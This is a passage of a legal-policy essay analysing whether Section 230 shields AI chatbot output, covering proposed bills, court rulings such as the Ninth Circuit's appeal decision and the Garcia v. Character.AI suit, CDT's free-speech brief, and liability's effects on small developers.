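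The clause would do little about state censorship. If a state made information about abortion pills unlawful, a chatbot that gave the information would have contributed the unlawful content. To meet that objection, Congress would have to limit the clause to particular claims, such as defamation and fraud, or keep Section 230's protection against certain state laws. The clause also would not satisfy people who believe that toolmakers should not be liable for their users' misconduct. When a user manipulates a chatbot into producing a false statement, a court would still have to decide how much of it came from the user.

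Whether the clause would change existing law depends on the dispute the courts have yet to settle. The clause closely follows the material contribution test and would probably have produced the same result in *Bouck v. Meta*. It would confirm the law as Cox and Wyden read it, but remove some of the immunity that Miers thinks the law provides.

### Carson's argument for acting early

On March 18, 2026, Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gave senators a reason to act even if Section 230 already excludes AI output. He doubted that courts would necessarily follow the law's plain text. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, Carson (2026) argued that a chatbot's output does not come from "another" provider because the company chose the training data, adjusted the model and set the conditions under which it runs.

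Carson's example was *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 appeals court decision. Before Section 230, a business that distributed other people's words could be liable for material it knew was harmful and kept distributing. The court held that Section 230 protected online services even after someone notified them of harmful posts. Carson feared that courts might extend immunity to AI in the same way, leaving Congress to spend a generation trying to correct them.

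This is a better argument for S. 1993 than the claim that AI companies already have a special privilege. An early decision in favor of immunity could shape many later cases, and people harmed in the meantime might never get to present their evidence. The signers wanted to leave room for debate, but delay also hurts those people. *Bouck*, decided six days after Carson testified, makes the danger look smaller, but a single trial court decision doesn't eliminate it.

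Carson urged Congress to pass a bill that he attributed to Hawley and Durbin. A footnote in Carson's *Learning From Section 230*, a republished version of his testimony, identifies it as S. 1993, a Hawley–Blumenthal bill that had already died. Hawley and Durbin's bill, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), concerns legal standards for AI products. Carson also accepted that Section 230 may still protect a platform that merely hosts posts its users made with AI. S. 1993 would remove that protection if the users had used the platform's own tool, so his position fits the narrower clause better than the bill he endorsed.

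The hearing gave little sign that Congress was ready to act. Lima-Strong (2026) reported in *Transcript* that senators from both parties largely rejected full repeal but did not agree on smaller changes. Cruz, by then the committee's chairman, warned that repeal would lead platforms to censor more.

### Later bills

The *Deepfake Liability Act* (2025), introduced that December by Representatives Jake Auchincloss and Celeste Maloy, would instead amend the definition of an information content provider so that creating or developing content includes doing so through "the use of a generative model." Auchincloss's office (2025) said this would clarify that Section 230 does not cover AI-generated content.

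This wording avoids two of the problems with S. 1993. It applies to users as well as companies, and it would not affect AI that only removes posts, because removing a post does not create content. But the wording leaves unclear whose use of the model counts. The musician uses the model by asking for a synthetic voice, while the provider uses it to generate that voice. The provider might still lose its immunity for the song unless courts kept asking who contributed the libel.

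The bill also goes well beyond AI. A service could rely on (c)(1) only if it had a reasonable process for dealing with cyberstalking and with intimate images shared or faked without consent. The changes would apply only to information made available after enactment, so they would not settle claims over the images Grok produced around the start of 2026.

Other proposals would end the dispute by repealing Section 230 for everyone. Durbin's office announced a sunset bill in December 2025, and Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 discussion draft would repeal the law two years after enactment, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Hawley has since proposed new liability. His bill with Senator Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, as Graham reported in October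 in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

None of these later proposals appears to directly reintroduce S. 1993. Neither CDT nor Ruane appears to have commented publicly on the Deepfake Liability Act's new definition, and CDT's signature on the 2023 letter does not show whether it would accept that wording.

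## What liability would mean for speech and innovation

A company that cannot invoke Section 230 may still win its case. The neighbor whom a chatbot falsely accused of fraud would have to show that the statement was false, that it harmed her reputation and that the company was at fault, which for a private person generally means at least careless. A senator would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. It isn't clear whose knowledge counts when no employee saw the statement before the user did. These fault rules come largely from the First Amendment. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, argues that many chatbot outputs are speech, but that the law can still punish content the amendment does not protect.

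The First Amendment can also help defeat claims over serious physical injuries. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, Tone (2026) describes two foragers who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* in 1988, ate mushrooms it had identified as safe and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, arguing that the book was a defective product and that the publisher should have checked it. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). It refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product and found that the publisher had no duty to investigate their accuracy. Section 230 would not have helped the publisher, because it does not cover printed books. The publisher won without a trial, but only after the case had passed its opening stage, and then had to defend the result on appeal.

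A chatbot that misidentified a mushroom would raise the same question, but the answer would be less certain because the court in *Winter* suggested that software might count as a product if it failed to do what its makers designed it to do. Much of the litigation over chatbots concerns similar questions. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), many of the first disputes over conversational AI involve legal theories that do not depend on Section 230.

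### The August 2026 ruling on appeals

Section 230 is most valuable to a company when it lets the company get out of a lawsuit early. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit made that harder in the western states with its ruling in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Meta faced thousands of lawsuits alleging, among other things, that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behavior. The trial judge found that Section 230 barred some claims but let others proceed, and Meta immediately appealed.

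A party to a federal lawsuit can normally appeal only after the final judgment. A defendant with immunity from suit, which is a right not to face trial at all, can appeal earlier because a trial would destroy that right before an appeals court could protect it. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the panel, held that Section 230 gives only a defense to liability, which a company can still assert on appeal after it loses. She pointed out that Congress has used explicit words when it wanted to spare defendants a trial, as in an antitrust law that protects them from the cost and risk of one, but Section 230 has no such words.

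A company can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a case under Section 230. If the judge agrees, the case ends as quickly as before. If the judge wrongly denies the request, the company may now have to exchange evidence and go through a trial before it can appeal, unless it gets permission to appeal sooner. Meta had asked for that permission in one group of cases, and the trial judge had refused.

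EFF called the result absurd. It cited the Ninth Circuit's own *Roommates.com* decision, in which the full court wrote that Section 230 must protect websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles." EFF predicted that services would remove lawful posts to avoid lawsuits, and that small services would suffer most. Nguyen's answer to the earlier decisions was that none had decided when a company may appeal. The privacy group EPIC, which filed a brief in the case, argued in the ruling's favor that appealing every decision separately also makes lawsuits longer and more expensive.

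The change is probably smaller than EFF fears. The Tenth Circuit reached the same conclusion in 2016, and no other appeals court had directly addressed the issue. But the change may affect AI companies more than social networks. Trial judges have decades of precedent about users' posts but very little about chatbots, so they may be more inclined to let a chatbot case continue while they make up their minds. The judge in the Meta litigation let some novel failure-to-warn claims continue "for now" because the law was "in some flux."

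### The *Garcia* case and CDT's brief

CDT's fullest argument about chatbots and free speech comes from a case in which the parties argued over the First Amendment, not Section 230. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him to take his own life, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Her claims included negligence and strict liability, which holds a company responsible for harm from a dangerous product even if the company was careful.

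Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. The company then needed the court's permission to appeal immediately, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by FIRE, a free speech group that supported an appeal. CDT and EFF filed a brief on June 23 asking Conway to grant permission. The brief lists two EFF lawyers as counsel and does not name Ruane.

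CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) describes a chain of human expression behind a chatbot's answer. Developers first choose the training data and hire people to label it. Reviewers then rate draft answers by the company's standards. A company could, for instance, tell them to give high ratings to answers that criticize abortion and low ratings to information about how to get one. Developers also write system prompts (standing instructions about how a chatbot should behave) and decide which subjects it should avoid.

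None of this gives developers complete control over the output. To show why developers might still be expressing themselves, CDT and EFF use the example of ELIZA, an early chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum programmed with rules for responding to particular words. When a user mentioned "my mother," ELIZA asked about other family members, but when a user mentioned "my father," it asked about the father. Weizenbaum could not predict every conversation, yet his rules conveyed a view of families. The comparison is helpful, but it is imperfect because Weizenbaum wrote the rules himself, while a modern developer influences a model's answers much less directly.

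Users also express themselves through chatbots. When someone asks for a poem about trees or a polite email about a neighbor's loud music, CDT and EFF consider the result "primarily the expression of the user." They also argue that users can direct a chatbot without meaning to, for example by describing their distress to one its developer designed to be comforting. This second argument is less convincing, because a person may prompt an answer without choosing its message, and it would be odd to treat someone as the author of advice they neither requested nor expected.

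CDT and EFF's remaining argument rests on readers' right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has long recognized. They argue that this right exists even if the source has no right to speak, so it does not matter that a chatbot is not a person. They cite a 1965 case about foreign propaganda, in which Justice William Brennan thought that Americans could have a right to receive the material regardless of the foreign government's own rights.

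CDT and EFF took no position on who should win the case. They wrote that even if outputs are recognized as speech, courts would still have to decide how strictly to review laws that burden chatbots, and using a chatbot could still create liability. They wanted an appeals court to decide whether and how the First Amendment applies because they feared that even a temporary refusal could encourage governments to control what chatbots say. As examples, they gave laws that might require chatbots to "teach the controversy" about evolution or forbid them to write wedding vows for same-sex couples.

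Conway refused the request in July. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would go forward even if the appeals court reversed her, and that deciding the issue would require examining Garcia's factual allegations. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings disclosed no terms and contained no admission of liability. The settlement came before any appeals court had ruled on whether the chatbot's output was speech.

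### Branum and her critics

In October 2025, Becca Branum, Ruane's deputy at CDT, discussed the lawsuits in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. She called Conway's refusal to decide whether outputs are speech a "punt," but one that avoided the consequences of ruling that they are not. Such a ruling, she said, "would open the door for any manner of viewpoint based restrictions." For example, a government might allow chatbots to give only answers that recognize two genders. She also compared chatbots to video games, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) when it struck down a ban on selling violent games to children.

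Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, disagreed that chatbot output conveys anyone's thoughts. He called the technology "purely a process of statistical correlation" and said that a chatbot operates on its own after some rough initial design. He found it repugnant to suggest that a child has a constitutional right to "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator."

Bergman's first point fairly challenges the idea that developers speak through a chatbot, especially when it writes something they tried to prevent, but it does not rebut Branum's argument about users. A state that banned a chatbot from discussing same-sex marriage would be keeping information from people who had asked for it, however the software generated its text. Bergman's second point is harder for CDT, because a general right to receive information does not explain why a company should escape liability for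 a harmful conversation with a particular child. *Brown* does not settle this either, since it concerned a ban on a whole category of games, not a suit over one person's death.

Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, said that even if an output is speech, it may also be incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation. She also thought that decades of Section 230 cases had encouraged people to assume everything online is speech. CDT could accept that some speech is unprotected, since its brief left room for liability, but the two sides would still disagree about where the limits lie. Eugene Volokh of Stanford's Hoover Institution observed that *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide romantically, and he did not want juries deciding whether such a portrayal was reasonable.

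### Whose expression, and whose content

The brief never mentions Section 230, but its account of developers' expression could make immunity harder to defend. CDT and EFF do not draw this inference themselves. If a chatbot's answer expresses the company's choices about data, ratings and instructions, it looks less like content from "another" provider. Carson drew on some of the same facts when he told senators that chatbot output does not come from someone else.

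Courts have already faced a similar problem with recommendations. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to include in a feed and how to arrange them as expression that the First Amendment can protect. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit then took what Crowell calls "a different tack" from courts that had applied Section 230 to algorithms. The case concerned Nylah Anderson, a 10-year-old girl who died after attempting a "blackout challenge" from a video that TikTok had recommended to her. The court reasoned that if a platform's selection of videos is its own expression, its recommendations are its own speech. Section 230 therefore did not protect TikTok from claims about the recommendation, even though someone else had made the video.

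The Ninth Circuit takes the opposite view. In *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc.*, decided on November 3, 2026, a woman alleged that Instagram's algorithms had connected sex traffickers with vulnerable users. The judges held that Section 230 barred her trafficking claim and that *Moody* had not overruled the circuit's earlier decision protecting recommendations. The ruling is not binding precedent, but it shows that the circuit still applies its older rule despite the reasoning in *Anderson*.

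The Ninth Circuit's approach fits the statute better. A newspaper expresses itself when it chooses which readers' letters to print, but its readers still wrote them. Congress meant Section 230 to protect that kind of choice about users' posts. A company can therefore have First Amendment rights in how it arranges material and immunity for the material itself, which is consistent with CDT's position in *Gonzalez*.

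A chatbot makes that combination harder to maintain because it usually writes the words as well as selecting the information. Even a court that rejected *Anderson* could hold a company responsible for an invented accusation. A limit in the Third Circuit's reasoning could help chatbot companies, though. The court suggested that TikTok might have had a better claim to immunity if Anderson had found the video through a search. A chatbot's user has also asked for something, but this similarity matters most when the chatbot returns somebody else's words.

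CDT can reduce the tension because its brief also attributes some outputs primarily to users. If a user dictates a lie and asks a chatbot to put it in an email, both the First Amendment argument and the Section 230 argument can treat the lie as the user's. The word "primarily" leaves some difficulty, since a company loses immunity for content it develops even in part. The right to receive information avoids the problem more completely, because a reader can have that right no matter who wrote the text.

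Samir Jain, CDT's vice president of policy, came closer than the brief to explaining how Section 230 might apply. In a podcast recorded in fall 2024 and transcribed in FIRE's *Does artificial intelligence have free speech rights?*, he said he expected the answer to depend on the facts. He found it hard to see how a system that hallucinates could have played no role in creating the content. He thought there was more of an argument for immunity if a system reproduced an image from its training data unchanged. His answer resembles EFF's later position, but he was discussing how courts might rule and did not present it as CDT policy.

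Jain also described Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question in *Moody* about whether a human is still making the expressive choice when a company tells an AI to remove hateful posts and lets it decide which posts are hateful. If not, then for some hallucinations a company might have neither First Amendment protection as a speaker, because no employee chose the message, nor Section 230 protection, because no other provider supplied it. The constitutional argument would then rest mainly on users' right to receive information.

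### What CDT and Ruane say about accountability

Ruane also emphasized users' interests on the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's panel in September 2026. She thought it "pretty clear" that AI involves speech interests, and said that they "particularly belong to the users" trying to understand the world through it. But she treated accountability as a problem that lawmakers and courts would have to address. She asked how existing civil rights laws apply to AI and whether they need adjusting, and how, if at all, the First Amendment applies when an AI agent buys the wrong airline tickets. The free speech argument seems much weaker there than for a chatbot's answer, because a bad purchase harms the customer through an action.

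On the same panel, Megan Iorio of EPIC said that some of developers' work on chatbots is expressive but much of it is not. That distinction could matter in a case like *Garcia*. A claim that a company failed to verify a user's age would threaten speech less than a claim that its chatbot should have avoided a subject, although age checks can also keep people from getting information.

CDT does not oppose state regulation of AI in general. In 2025 it opposed a proposed federal freeze on state AI laws. That position is compatible with its objection to S. 1993, which partly concerned the state laws that Section 230 holds back. Section 230 blocks state laws only where they conflict with its protection, while a general freeze could also stop states from regulating AI that has little to do with speech. In the *Garcia* brief, CDT and EFF worried about state controls on chatbot answers, and also that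 nationwide restrictions on content might follow if Congress displaced state rules.

Congress has two broader plans to consider. The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court when those systems cause harm. In their summary of the bill for Congress, its sponsors argue that companies often rush products to market without designing them for safety, and that "innovation and safety are not mutually exclusive." Developers and the businesses that deploy their systems could both be liable. According to Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, the bill rules out possible Section 230 immunity arguments. The bill could also weaken the defense that worked for the mushroom book's publisher, because a court could no longer dismiss a claim under the act on the ground that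 a chatbot is not a product. But Congress cannot remove constitutional protection by classifying AI systems as products, so a company could still argue that a particular claim punished protected speech.

The White House released its own legislative framework on March 20, 2026. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains that it followed a December 2025 executive order seeking a uniform federal policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* examines the framework and finds that users, developers and models do not fit neatly into Section 230's division between those who provide content and those who host it. Neither CDT nor Ruane appears to have taken a public position on the AI LEAD Act or the White House framework.

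### Small developers

Opponents of the AI LEAD Act argue that unclear liability could deter startups, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The basic reasoning is sound, because lawsuits are expensive even for small defendants, and a startup with the $55,000 monthly budget that Keller described could run out of money before it won. Lawyers also cannot tell founders whether Section 230 applies to their products, and investors may not want to fund the litigation needed to find out.

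There is much less evidence for AI developers than for websites. Copyright suits over users' videos bankrupted Veoh. EFF's warning about the August ruling also concerns services that host other people's speech, and it includes no cost figures. A small company with a chatbot for accountants has far fewer users than a video site and more control over what the chatbot does. It may be much less likely to face a serious claim, though legal bills could still ruin it. None of these sources measures how liability has affected investment in AI startups or how many survive.

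Character.AI is the most relevant example, and it supports both sides. Former Google engineers founded the company in 2021, and it soon faced several lawsuits over harm to children. After the suits began, it announced safety features for teenagers and later barred people under 18 from open-ended chats. The timing suggests that the threat of liability may have encouraged it to protect children, as supporters of product liability would expect, though public criticism may have too. But the ban also cut off teenagers who had come to no harm, and free speech groups worry about such broad restrictions. The settlement terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell what the cases cost or how much Google paid.

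John McGinnis, a Northwestern law professor quoted in JURIST, opposes strict liability because courts see the people an AI system harms more easily than those it helps. A company that must pay for every visible injury might withdraw a system that does more good than harm. The argument is weaker against negligence, which lets a company defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. Negligence cases can still be expensive because the company has to produce evidence of that care.

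Ruane's question about who in the chain is responsible also bears on competition, although she did not put it that way. Many small companies build their products on a larger company's model and have little control over its training. If they were liable for the model's mistakes, they could bear a risk that the larger company was better able to reduce. If only the model's developer were liable, a small company would have less reason to test its own product, and the developer might restrict what all its customers could build.
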